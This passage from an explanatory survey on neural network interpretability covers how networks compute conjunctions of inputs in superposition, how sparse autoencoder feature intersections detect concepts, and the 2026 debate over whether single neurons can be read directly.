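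The direct solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1):

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A network can give each pair of inputs its own neuron, which is on exactly when both inputs are on and isn't affected by the other inputs. Thresholding that neuron at zero detects the pair's AND perfectly, but 100 inputs require 4,950 neurons.

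### Sharing neurons between pairs

In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron sums a random subset of the inputs, each with a weight of 1, and subtracts 1 from the total. It is on whenever at least two inputs in its subset are on, so it helps detect every pair in the subset. To compute the AND of a particular pair, the readout averages the activations of all the neurons whose subsets include both inputs.

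The error comes from other active inputs. If only one member of the pair is active, a neuron in the pair's set still fires if it reads another active input. If neither member is active, it fires if it reads two other active inputs. Averaging over the set keeps the error small as long as most of its neurons read none of the other active inputs.

Suppose a pair's set has ten neurons, and each neuron reads any other input with 10% probability. The table shows the expected average and the chance that all ten neurons are on.

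| Inputs on in total | State of the pair | Expected average | All ten neurons on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both on | 1.1 | 100% |
| 3 | One on | 0.2 | under 0.0001% |
| 3 | Neither on | 0.03 | under 0.0001% |
| 10 | Both on | 1.8 | 100% |
| 10 | One on | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| 10 | Neither on | 0.35 | 0.0002% |

Requiring all ten neurons to be on therefore recovers the pair. This test never misses a true pair, because every neuron in the set has an activation of at least 1 when both inputs are on. With ten inputs on, it also works better than a cut-off on the neurons' average activation. A cut-off of 1.35 would miss 3.5% of the true pairs and give a false alarm on 6.3% of the pairs with one input on. A very active neuron can make up for a silent one in the average, even though a single silent neuron is enough to show that the two inputs are not both on.

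False alarms still lower precision. When ten of 100 inputs are on, 45 pairs have both inputs on and 900 have only one on. If every set had ten neurons, about seven of the 900 would cause a false alarm, giving a precision of 87%. In a random network, some sets are smaller and cause more false alarms.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of order (log m)⁸/ε² is enough for a fixed s. This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but the result only describes very large m. For 100 inputs, (log m)⁸ is about 200,000, or forty times the number of pairs. If the hidden constant were 1 and ε were 0.5, the guaranteed width would be smaller than the direct solution's only above about 33,000 inputs. When the inputs arrive in superposition, the width grows roughly with the square root of m, because the layer has to recover each input approximately before combining it with others.

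### Pairs that can be read from random weights

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer can solve the problem without training. Its weights are drawn from a normal distribution, and its neurons have no bias terms. For each pair of inputs, the readout adds the activations of neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When both inputs are on, weights of the same sign produce larger positive and negative sums. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the same-sign neurons have a higher average activation. When at most one of the two inputs is on, both groups have the same average activation and cancel out.

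In these networks, only the weighted readout detects the AND of two inputs. The natural set of neurons to use as a detector would be those with positive weights for both inputs, but they all fire when just one of the inputs is on. A third input can also switch some of them off through its negative weights, even when both of the first two are on.

This result also limits what a probe can show. A probe may be able to read the AND of two concepts from a layer even if the network never learned to compute it and never uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain an earlier finding that probes on language models can detect the XOR ("one or the other but not both") of arbitrary concepts.

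### A trained network that uses every neuron for every pair

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the universal-AND problem to see which solution they learn. Most of his networks had 100 inputs, with exactly three on at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a trained linear readout. Each input entered separately, not in superposition. Almost all pairs have both inputs off, so he weighted the errors to give equal importance to three groups of pairs: those with zero, one and two inputs on. He also used weight decay, which penalises large weights.

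The trained networks didn't match the sparse construction. Each neuron was connected to every input and used only two weights, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. There was no discernible pattern in which inputs got which weight. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights on those two inputs. The table shows each class's activation when all other inputs are off, using Newgas's illustrative constant of 0.05.

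| Class | Positive weights | Neither input on | Only x₁ on | Only x₂ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ and x₂ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁ | x₁ only | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | x₂ only | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | neither | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. Other inputs add noise to each neuron, and the readout reduces this noise by averaging over the many neurons in each class. With different weights, the readout can compute XOR from the same neurons, so the layer isn't specialised for AND.

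Joint firing is a poor detector in this circuit. About 560 of the 1,000 neurons are in class A for a given pair, and when no other input is on, they are on even if the pair is off. A threshold of 0.2 would fix that if no other input were ever on. But a third active input lowers about a quarter of these neurons from 0.25 to 0, so the full set almost never fires together. A slightly larger constant would keep those neurons just above zero, and joint firing would then work for three active inputs but fail for four. Counting the active neurons is more robust than requiring all of them to fire, and it can detect the pair. With Newgas's values and three inputs on, about 75% of the class A neurons are on if the pair is complete, 56% if one member is on and 42% if neither is.

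Newgas found the same design for almost every width he tried, with more noise in narrower layers. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for the direct solution, training spread each pair over the whole layer. The number of active inputs mattered more. When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, and especially when there were no more neurons than inputs, some networks learned only a sum, roughly 0.4(x₁ + x₂), and others left the first layer's weights unchanged and relied on the readout. The sum doesn't solve the universal-AND problem, since it gives 0.4 when one input is on, but a cut-off of 0.6 would turn it into a detector. With 50 inputs on and 100 neurons, class C disappeared and the weights no longer took just two values.

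Newgas argues that the dense circuit has less noise than the sparse one when few inputs are on, because it averages over more neurons. The argument relies on approximations for large networks that don't apply well to the ones he trained. In the sparse construction, a neuron reads each input with probability (log m)²/√d, where m is the number of inputs and d is the number of neurons. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this is 67%, so the construction is hardly sparse at that size. Weight decay may be the better explanation here, since it favours many small weights over a few large ones. Newgas reports that binary weights improve the loss only by a constant factor over other random weights, and he doesn't expect such a clean pattern in larger models.

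### Limits on the number of conjunctions

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, give a lower bound on the number of neurons a network needs when both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition. If a network computes the ANDs of m′ chosen pairs, its weights must encode which pairs were chosen, and there are so many possible lists of pairs that this takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If each weight matrix is n by n and each weight holds a fixed number of bits, then n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). Ignoring constants, a million pairs need about 3,700 neurons. By contrast, the number of neurons needed just to store m′ concepts grows with log m′.

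Hänni and colleagues' simplest construction uses fewer neurons than this because its inputs and outputs aren't in superposition. Its weight matrices have a separate column for each input and a separate readout for each pair, so they can hold far more information than a square matrix of the same width.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network whose width, of order √m′ log m′, is close to their limit. In Hänni and colleagues' network, each input has its own random set of neurons, and a pair uses the overlap of its two inputs' sets. Adler and Shavit instead give each pair its own random set, or code, and connect both inputs to all the neurons in it. Each of these neurons computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the next layer averages their outputs and removes the remaining noise. This works when each input belongs to few pairs. For inputs that belong to many, they use one set per input.

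A pair of inputs can be recovered from its code by checking whether all the neurons in the code fire together. They all fire when both inputs are on, and other active inputs are unlikely to switch on the whole code by accident. The basic proof allows only two active inputs. Allowing v active inputs increases the required width by a factor of v · 2ᵛ · log m, where v · 2ᵛ is 8 for two inputs and 10,240 for ten.

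### Codes in trained networks

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found such codes in networks whose weights came from ordinary training. One network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. Each input belonged to one of eight pairs, and the network was trained to output yes if both inputs in at least one pair were on. Between two and six inputs were on at a time.

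Both inputs of a pair had positive weights on the same neurons. The code for inputs 3 and 11 consisted of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the code for inputs 9 and 13 consisted of neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Each neuron also had a negative bias, so one active input was usually not enough to switch it on. Neuron 4 responded to four pairs. When inputs 3 and 4 were on, which was not one of the eight pairs, they activated only neurons 0 and 4, two of the six neurons in the code for 3 and 11.

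A conjunction of all six neurons rejects this case and many cases in which other pairs are complete. The codes for inputs 9 and 13 and for inputs 5 and 12 together contain four of the six neurons, but not neurons 4 or 12. The conjunction could still miss the true pair, because another active input with negative weights can switch off part of the code. Adler and colleagues read the codes from the weights and didn't measure how often the neurons fire together.

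The network's own output is a weighted sum that also uses evidence against a pair. Neuron 3 is on when inputs 3 and 4 are on, and its negative output weight cancels the weak positive signal from neurons 0 and 4. Neuron 3 hardly responds to inputs 3 and 11 because its weights for them have opposite signs. A rule that requires the six code neurons to be on and neuron 3 to be off would use the same evidence, much like Gopinath and colleagues' rules with off conditions.

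Training produced overlapping codes even though eight pairs would have fitted into 16 neurons without any sharing. Adler and colleagues suggest this happens because there are many more solutions with overlaps than without. In another test, with 32 inputs and conjunctions of four inputs each, errors began to appear once there were about as many conjunctions as hidden neurons. This is far below the theoretical limit, which grows almost as fast as the square of the number of neurons.

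Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found codes for single inputs in a 50-neuron network trained to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, about two of which were non-zero at a time. An earlier network for this task appeared to compute in superposition, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of inputs and outputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the connection that caused the mixing. With the usual squared error, the network then learned half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well.

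Each input had a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. Given these counts, two codes share only about half a neuron on average. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the codes by taking the activations that one input produced and placing them on the neurons in another input's code. The network's largest output was then always the one for the second input, so the set of active neurons, rather than their exact activations, identifies the input.

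Checking whether all the neurons in an input's code fire together should therefore be a good way to detect that the input is positive. Checking the codes of two inputs together, about eleven neurons in total, should be a good way to detect their AND. This method could miss a positive input when another input is negative and shares a neuron with its code. The weighted readout is still needed to recover the input's size, which on/off states omit.

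These codes resemble a Bloom filter, a data structure that gives each item several positions in a row of bits and switches those bits on when the item is added. An item counts as present if all its bits are on, so every added item is found, but an item that was never added sometimes counts as present too. The LessWrong post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* describes a small trained network that gives each token a code of a few neurons. Its hidden layer approximates the union of the active codes, and its outputs are linear readouts from that union. The post doesn't yet offer a complete explanation of the trained network and cautions that the network reveals little directly about larger models.

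### Reading pairs from a superposed vector

A linear readout with a cut-off can detect pairs even where no small set of neurons codes for them. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store each input as a random direction in a layer, so every neuron helps represent every input. For each pair, a separate unit adds the readings for the two inputs and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a cut-off. The total is roughly 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two inputs are on, so a cut-off of 1.5 is midway between the totals for one input and for both.

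Their formulas describe the limit of large networks, so they give only a rough estimate for a million inputs with ten on. About 2,200 neurons are enough to read every pair correctly with high probability at a cut-off of 1.5, and 1,400 are enough at the best cut-off, about 1.63. A higher cut-off helps because nearly ten million pairs have one input on and only 45 have both on, so the largest errors are bigger among the pairs with one input on.

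Li and colleagues also show that making the expected number of errors negligible takes more neurons, about 2,600 and 1,500 for the two cut-offs. If interference makes the reading for one input unusually high, it can cause errors in many pairs that contain this input at once. A few such cases therefore account for a large share of all errors. These errors are far from independent, like the false alarms of neurons with related labels.

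In these networks, checking whether neurons fire together can't replace the weighted sum, because no particular neurons belong to a given pair of inputs and the other active inputs can push any neuron above or below zero.

### How far the results carry to language models

Inputs in the toy tasks are sparse, almost independent, and binary or nearly so. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts may come in degrees, and that it is unclear how many are sparse. Their proofs show that suitable weights exist but, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, don't guarantee that training will find them or that a probe fitted to limited data will find the readout.

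The trained networks also differ in how they arrange the computation. Newgas's networks spread the AND of every pair of inputs over the whole layer, while the other two groups found small codes. The tasks, losses and penalties on large weights all differed, so the results don't predict which arrangement a language model uses. Joint firing detects pairs well in small codes but poorly in dense circuits. The argument that a silent neuron disproves a pair holds only for codes in which no other input can switch a neuron off.

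The three "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in a real model look like a small code. More general evidence is indirect. Hänni and colleagues cite, as weak evidence, experiments on GPT-2 small in which slight changes to the activations barely affected the output, as would happen if later layers corrected small errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions newer experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that point to error correction for specific features in large language models. Error correction would help a model tolerate interference between codes, but it would be just as useful for dense representations.

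To test whether training produced a readable conjunction in a language model, a researcher can look for the same conjunction in a copy of the model with random weights. If it is equally readable there, it may be readable in any sufficiently wide layer, even without training.

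## Intersections of sparse autoencoder features

In some of the toy networks, a few neurons fired together only when a particular pair of inputs was on. In real models, the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are natural candidates for such sets, because training keeps most of them at zero on any given input. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, works out which concepts a set of SAE features can detect in principle, then measures how well sets from trained SAEs detect concepts.

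### Detection, separation and approximation

Their detector is a plain conjunction. The region of a set of features contains every input on which all the features in the set are above zero. All other features can be in either state, so a region is much broader than a complete on/off pattern. Zhang and colleagues call such a set a unit and compare its region with a concept by three increasingly strict standards:

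- Detection: the region contains the inputs that have the concept. A feature that is always on passes this test for every concept.
- Separation: the region also contains none of the other inputs in the data, so precision and recall are both 100%.
- Approximation: the region matches the concept throughout the space of activations, including places where the data has no inputs.

Suppose a dataset contains only dogs and cars. One flat boundary may separate the two groups perfectly, but everything on the dogs' side counts as a dog, including any boats there. Approximating the group of dogs would require boundaries on all sides of it.

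### Two separation theorems

A ReLU feature is on wherever its weighted sum is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Let C be the inputs with the concept and D the inputs without it, both as points in activation space. The convex hull of C, written Conv(C), is the smallest convex region that contains C. In a plane, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A bar over a set adds its limit points, which are points that members of the set come arbitrarily close to. If C is closed and bounded, then

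one feature can separate C from D if and only if Conv(C) and the closure of Conv(D) have no point in common, and

a finite set of features can separate C from D if and only if Conv(C) and the closure of D have no point in common.

The closure of a set is the set with its limit points added. A single feature has to separate the concept from the whole hull of the other inputs, while a set of features only has to separate it from the inputs themselves.

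For example, take five equally common clusters of points in a plane, each with a radius of 1. The concept is the central cluster, and the others are four units above, below and to either side of it. No single line can separate the central cluster from the others, because it lies inside their convex hull. Four features together can separate it, even though each fires on four of the five clusters.

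| Features that must be on | Clusters in the region | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 2 | centre, left, top, bottom | 25% | 0.40 |
| x < 2, x > −2 | centre, top, bottom | 33% | 0.50 |
| x < 2, x > −2, y < 2 | centre, bottom | 50% | 0.67 |
| x < 2, x > −2, y < 2, y > −2 | centre | 100% | 1.00 |

Someone who inspected these features one at a time would find nothing in them about the centre cluster in particular.

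The condition for sets is necessary because the region where all the ReLU features in a set are active is convex, like the regions of neurons in a single layer. If a layer represents temperature along a line, no set of these features can detect "extreme weather", because any set that is active for very hot and very cold days is also active for mild days, which lie between them on the line.

The condition is also sufficient. A flat boundary can separate any non-concept point outside the hull of C from the hull, and Zhang and colleagues prove that finitely many such boundaries exclude all of these points. The proof doesn't bound the number of features needed. If each other concept can be separated from the concept by a single boundary, the set needs at most one feature per other concept, or nine for a dataset with ten classes.

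Limit points matter only for infinite collections. Suppose the inputs with the concept are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and the inputs without it are the numbers above 1, up to 2. A region that includes 1 also includes numbers slightly above it, so perfect separation is impossible, though a feature that is on below 1 misses only the point 1. With a finite dataset, perfect separation is possible as long as no input without the concept lies in the concept's hull.

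The theorems still hold with a threshold above zero, because this moves a feature's boundary parallel to itself and the theorems allow boundaries in any position. Some SAEs have such a threshold built in through the JumpReLU activation function, which outputs zero unless the weighted sum exceeds a learned value. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each JumpReLU feature is still active exactly when the input is on one side of a flat boundary.

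A linear probe on the layer's activations also has a single flat boundary, so it can separate the same concepts as one freely chosen feature. A set of features can separate more. But the theorems are about features that someone could construct, and a trained SAE may lack the features that a concept needs, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity rather than boundaries around human concepts. A probe avoids this problem because its boundary is fitted to the concept.

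Approximation is much harder than separation. Zhang and colleagues prove that sets of ReLU features can approximate a concept as closely as desired only if the concept is convex, apart from a negligible part. For smooth convex concepts in r dimensions, their upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/(r−1)), where m is the number of features. Halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as many features in four dimensions and about 180 times as many in sixteen. Activations of real models often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a tight boundary around a concept may be unrealistic, even when a few features can separate it from the rest of the data.

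### How many concepts the sets could name

If each concept has its own set of at most k of the SAE's d features, then

number of concepts ≤ (d choose 1) + (d choose 2) + … + (d choose k),

where "d choose r" is the number of ways to pick r features out of d. With one feature per concept, a million concepts need a million features. With sets of up to three, 182 features would be enough, because they form 1,004,913 such sets.

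This bound counts sets regardless of which inputs activate them. Two sets can have the same region, and many regions are empty or match no concept a person would name. In an SAE with 4,096 features, exactly 32 of which are active on each input, every input activates 4,960 triples. There are 11.4 billion possible triples, so the average triple is active on one input in 2.3 million. A larger SAE has more candidate sets, but their usefulness depends on where the features' boundaries lie and how often the features fire together.

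### Results for trained SAEs

Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial clusters, photographs and text. The photographs came from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and the image model DINOv3 converted them into activations. The text was sentences from Yelp reviews, each labelled with its review's star rating. To build a set, the group usually ranked the features by individual F1 and intersected the best ones, whereas Dalal and colleagues had chosen their ensembles by label. On small SAEs, an exhaustive search found sets with fewer features but only slightly higher F1.

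| Concept | Type of SAE | F1 of one feature | F1 of the best set | Features in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial cluster surrounded by others | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Artificial cluster surrounded by others | Top-K | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |
| Artificial cluster at the edge | ReLU | 0.475 | 0.996 | 3 |
| Photographs of tench, a fish | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| Sentences from one-star reviews | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

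The results for the surrounded cluster fit the theorem, since no single boundary can isolate it. However, these results are the best of ten training runs, and the scores varied substantially between runs.

Adding features can help even when a single boundary is enough to separate the concept. One boundary is enough for the cluster at the edge, and a feature in another SAE separated it perfectly. Similarly, a linear classifier fitted to the DINOv3 activations separated tench from the other nine classes with an error of about one in 100,000, the lowest of any class. The five features therefore made up for an SAE that had no single feature with the right boundary.

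The small gain for one-star reviews may be partly due to the labels. An angry review can contain a neutral sentence about when the customer arrived, which is still labeled one-star. No detector can reliably identify such sentences from their wording.

A fitted linear readout did better than the feature sets overall. On Imagenette, a linear support vector machine reached an F1 of about 0.998, compared with 0.897 for the best evaluated combinations of Top-K features and 0.752 for ReLU features. The exact gap isn't reliable, because the classifier was scored on the data used to fit it and was supervised differently from the sets. But the sets can in theory use several boundaries, and this gave them no advantage here.

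In another experiment, the group left all tench images out of SAE training and then looked for a set of features that detects tench. With ReLU features, the best F1 was 0.74, compared with 0.87 when training included tench. Precision was high, at 94%, but recall was only 61%. The experiment shows that existing features can be recombined to detect a concept absent from SAE training. It doesn't show that they can detect something the underlying model doesn't represent, because DINOv3 had already separated tench from the other classes. Precision would also be much lower if tench were rarer than one image in ten.

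### Why F1 rises and then falls

As with the neurons in the first worked example, adding features to the set raises F1 at first by removing false alarms, then lowers it by losing correct detections. The number of features at which F1 peaks depends mainly on L₀, the average number of features active per input. In SAEs with a low L₀, adding a second feature usually makes the detector worse. A likely reason is that each feature covers only part of the concept, like Gurnee and colleagues' neurons for different kinds of athlete. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this tiling in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* If so, counting the concept as present when any of these features is active would work better than requiring all of them.

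At intermediate values of L₀, F1 typically rises and then falls as features are added to the intersection. In dense SAEs, the features are broad and often fire on the same inputs, so each added feature removes few false positives and F1 rises slowly. Across concepts, the correlation between L₀ and the best number of features was between 0.76 and 0.82. At a similar L₀, ReLU SAEs with more features tended to need smaller sets, particularly on Imagenette.

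### Top-K as a relative threshold

In a Top-K SAE, a feature fires only if its weighted sum is positive and among the K largest on that input. Its threshold therefore varies with how strongly the other features respond, so a single feature can have boundaries that a ReLU feature can't.

In the five-cluster example, suppose one feature has a constant weighted sum of 2 and the other four have the sums x, −x, y and −y. If K = 1, the constant feature fires exactly where none of the other sums exceeds 2. This region is the square around the centre cluster, which the four ReLU features pick out together.

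With a larger K, the region of a single feature may not be convex. Zhang and colleagues give an example with K = 2 and three features whose weighted sums are 1, x + 2 and −x + 2.

| x | Sum of feature 1 | Sum of feature 2 | Sum of feature 3 | Features that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

Feature 1 fires at both ends but not in the middle, although its own sum never changes. If x were temperature, feature 1 would detect both extreme heat and extreme cold, which no set of ReLU features can do without also firing in between. The hull condition therefore doesn't limit Top-K features in the same way.

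The real data had 15 concepts: ten image classes and five star ratings. Among ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts had their best F1 with more than one feature. When Top-K SAEs were also included, a single Top-K feature had the highest F1 for 12 of the 15, reaching 0.98 for tench. Competition between features helps explain why a single Top-K feature can do better than a set. The single-feature rule is simpler to read, but whether the feature fires on an image also depends on how strongly other features respond, so it can't be worked out from the feature's own weights.

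Competition can also switch off a feature that should be on. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, note that when K is fixed, every newly active feature must displace another. Adding "yellow" to "shovel" can therefore switch off some of the features for "shovel". To see whether this also happens without a fixed K, they added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and compared the features active on the noun before and after. In their main tests, on a small Gemma 3 model, some features active for the plain noun switched off when compatible adjectives were added, even though the noun still applied. A strict conjunction that included one of those features would fail to detect the concept when the adjectives were present.

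### The concept lattice

A set's region may be easy to describe even when it isn't the concept a researcher was looking for. Zhang and colleagues organise all such regions with formal concept analysis, which Rudolf Wille introduced in 1981. This mathematical method starts from a table of which features are on for which inputs.

| Picture | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | on | on | off |
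| Dog on a sofa | on | on | off |
| Dog on grass | on | off | on |
| Cow on grass | on | off | on |
| Empty sofa | off | on | off |

Two operations connect the rows and columns. f(C) is the set of features that are on for every input in a group C, and g(M) is the set of inputs for which every feature in a set M is on. A pair (C, M) is a formal concept if f(C) = M and g(M) = C, so each determines the other. For example, the group "animals on a sofa" and the feature set {A, B} form a formal concept.

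Feature A is the only feature that is on for both dogs, and it is also on for the cat and the cow. The smallest region that contains both dogs is therefore "animal", and no set of these features can detect every dog with a precision above 50%. The concepts "dog" and "animal" map to the same region.

The table has six formal concepts. They form the lattice when ordered by which groups of pictures contain which others, with all five pictures at the top and the empty group at the bottom. "Animal" lies above "animals on a sofa" and "animals on grass". Adding a feature to a set either moves its region down the lattice or leaves it unchanged.

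The group used the lattice on artificial data with overlapping clusters to find out when a set of features is likely to mislead someone inspecting it. They selected the best set for each cluster, then labelled that set with the cluster it fitted best. If the lattice region of the original cluster contained another whole cluster, the new label was wrong in 80% to 83% of cases, so a good detector for one concept can look like a detector for another. If the region contained no other cluster but lay inside another cluster's region, the label was wrong in fewer than 5% of cases.

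### First letters in a language model

The group then applied the lattice to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model that Google released in 2024. They used 168,964 of its tokens, all made up of English letters, and 36 ReLU and Top-K SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each. The human concepts were the 26 possible first letters of a token. Because the tokens were isolated words and word fragments, the test can reveal features for spelling and word meaning but not for anything that depends on a longer text.

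The task of identifying a token's first letter comes from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), which compared linear probes with the SAE feature closest to each probe. No SAE matched the probes. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have letter features with low precision and high recall. In the later work, a probe on Gemma's activations identified the first letter of new tokens with 96% accuracy.

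To find a letter's place in the lattice, Zhang and colleagues looked for features that fire on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. The standard method would intersect the regions of all these features, but the tokens that each feature misses add up, so the intersection contained less than 70% of the letter's tokens in 84% of cases for Top-K SAEs and 99% for ReLU SAEs. They therefore used the region of just one of these features, the one that fires on the fewest tokens.

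Only 5% of the 936 SAE-letter combinations gave a region that matched the letter, even by a loose standard of 70% precision and recall. Most often (55% of cases), the region contained nearly all of the letter's tokens but was 2.7 times as large as that set of tokens. The region for "b", for example, also included "getBean" and "listBox". Tokens with the letter as the second character were especially common among the extra tokens, so the features seem to respond to something like "this letter near the start".

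Adding features to the set removed few of these false alarms. For five of the SAEs, the researchers started with the main feature for each letter and added up to four others, choosing those that raised F1 the most on the training tokens. The table shows the average over all letters.

| SAE | Features active per token | F1 of the main feature | F1 with up to four more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, 4,000 features | 40 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
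| Top-K, 65,000 features | 40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Top-K, 65,000 features | 160 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Top-K, 65,000 features | 640 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| ReLU, 65,000 features | 187 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The gain was largest where the main feature was broadest. With 640 features active per token, the main feature fired on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters.

An intersection of features can't detect tokens that its main feature misses. Some of these misses come from absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one. In one Top-K SAE, the feature for "s" missed 682 of the test tokens that begin with "s". On 306 of them, a feature for the letters "st" fired instead. That feature also fires on "estanding" and "RestController", so it isn't just a narrower version of the "s" feature. Requiring both features to be active would be a poor way to detect words that begin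 with "st", because the "st" feature often fires in place of the "s" feature on those words.

The relative threshold causes many of these misses. In the sparsest Top-K SAEs, the main letter feature had a positive weighted sum on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a more specific feature for the letter fired, so it would have counted as active with an ordinary threshold of zero. But that threshold would also make many other features count as active, so it isn't a complete solution.

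### Intersections with a meaning of their own

Conjunctions were more useful when the group started from features instead of human concepts. They took 120 pairs of features that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For each pair, they gave a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, 30 tokens inside the intersection and 30 similar tokens outside it, and asked it to find a rule for the intersection. In a separate query, they gave the model only the rule and asked it to pick out new tokens that fit.

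For 37 of the 120 feature pairs (31%), a rule predicted the intersection, meaning the tokens that activate both features, with an F1 above 0.7. Rules reached that score in only 1% to 4% of cases for tokens that activate one feature but not the other, so the intersection is usually easier to interpret than the remaining tokens.

The language model classified 14 of the 37 intersections as the obvious common meaning of the two features. One feature responded to ancient names and places, such as "Mesopotamia" and "Hadrian", and another to words for old or outdated things, such as "archaic" and "vintage". Their intersection consisted of words such as "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". In 16 cases, the intersection captured only part of what the features had in common.

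The other seven were more surprising, because the language model identified no common meaning in the two features. In one case, one feature responded to forms of "add" and their translations, and the other to verbs for sorting and arranging. Together they picked out verbs such as "add", "insert", "attach" and "delete", with an F1 of 0.94. As with Gurnee and colleagues' three neurons for "social security", inspecting the features separately would not have revealed what they detect together.

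These scores are probably too favourable. The test samples contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group, so a broad rule lost little precision. For the region of "b", one rule scored 0.93 on such a sample but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. When Zhang and colleagues treated each of the 37 rules as a concept and tested the intersections against it on separate tokens, average precision was 73% but average recall was only 41%. So the intersection for "add" and "insert" may reliably indicate that meaning when it fires, but its failure to fire is weak evidence that the meaning is absent.

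The language model could not describe a pattern in six of the 120 intersections, including one between two features that fired together 18 times as often as chance. Bhalla and colleagues warn that features can fire together because they represent parts of the same concept, because their concepts often occur together, or because some features fire on almost everything. The selection rule excludes the last explanation, since a feature that fires on half of all tokens can't fire with another more than twice as often as chance. Some of the six may also have a meaning that the language model did not identify.

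## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons can be read by inspection

A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may have a single meaning that nobody has spotted. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this is usually the case. He claims that most neurons have one main job, often with a few smaller jobs that grew out of it, and that researchers can study them directly without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. If he is right, the neurons in a conjunction already have usable labels. His critics doubt that these labels are precise enough. They also doubt that labels for single neurons would explain what the neurons do together.

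Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped establish the view he now rejects. He co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which popularised the idea of polysemantic neurons, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI to label neurons automatically. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and its audits of language models preliminary, and has announced a more detailed companion paper.

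### The cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in Inception v1, which Google built in 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts that researchers believed it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Cammarata looked again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, searching for a single thing they might show, and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle.

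Any two things have something in common, so a shared property explains little unless it predicts how the neuron responds to something new. There is some evidence that the V shape does. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't fire for a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. The dobermann is a less convincing example than the snail because its head is also wedge-shaped, so "pointed" can't be the whole description. A proper test of the label would count how often the neuron activates for many V shapes that are neither cats nor cars, and for cats and cars that show no V.

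An invented example shows why such a count matters. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic discussion of the essay, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things, and suggests that they might all be made in Italy. That label fits every item, but it also fits thousands of other products, and it is wrong if the neuron does not respond to most of them. A broad label is easy to find after the fact, and it can be confirmed only by testing it on items that were not used to come up with it.

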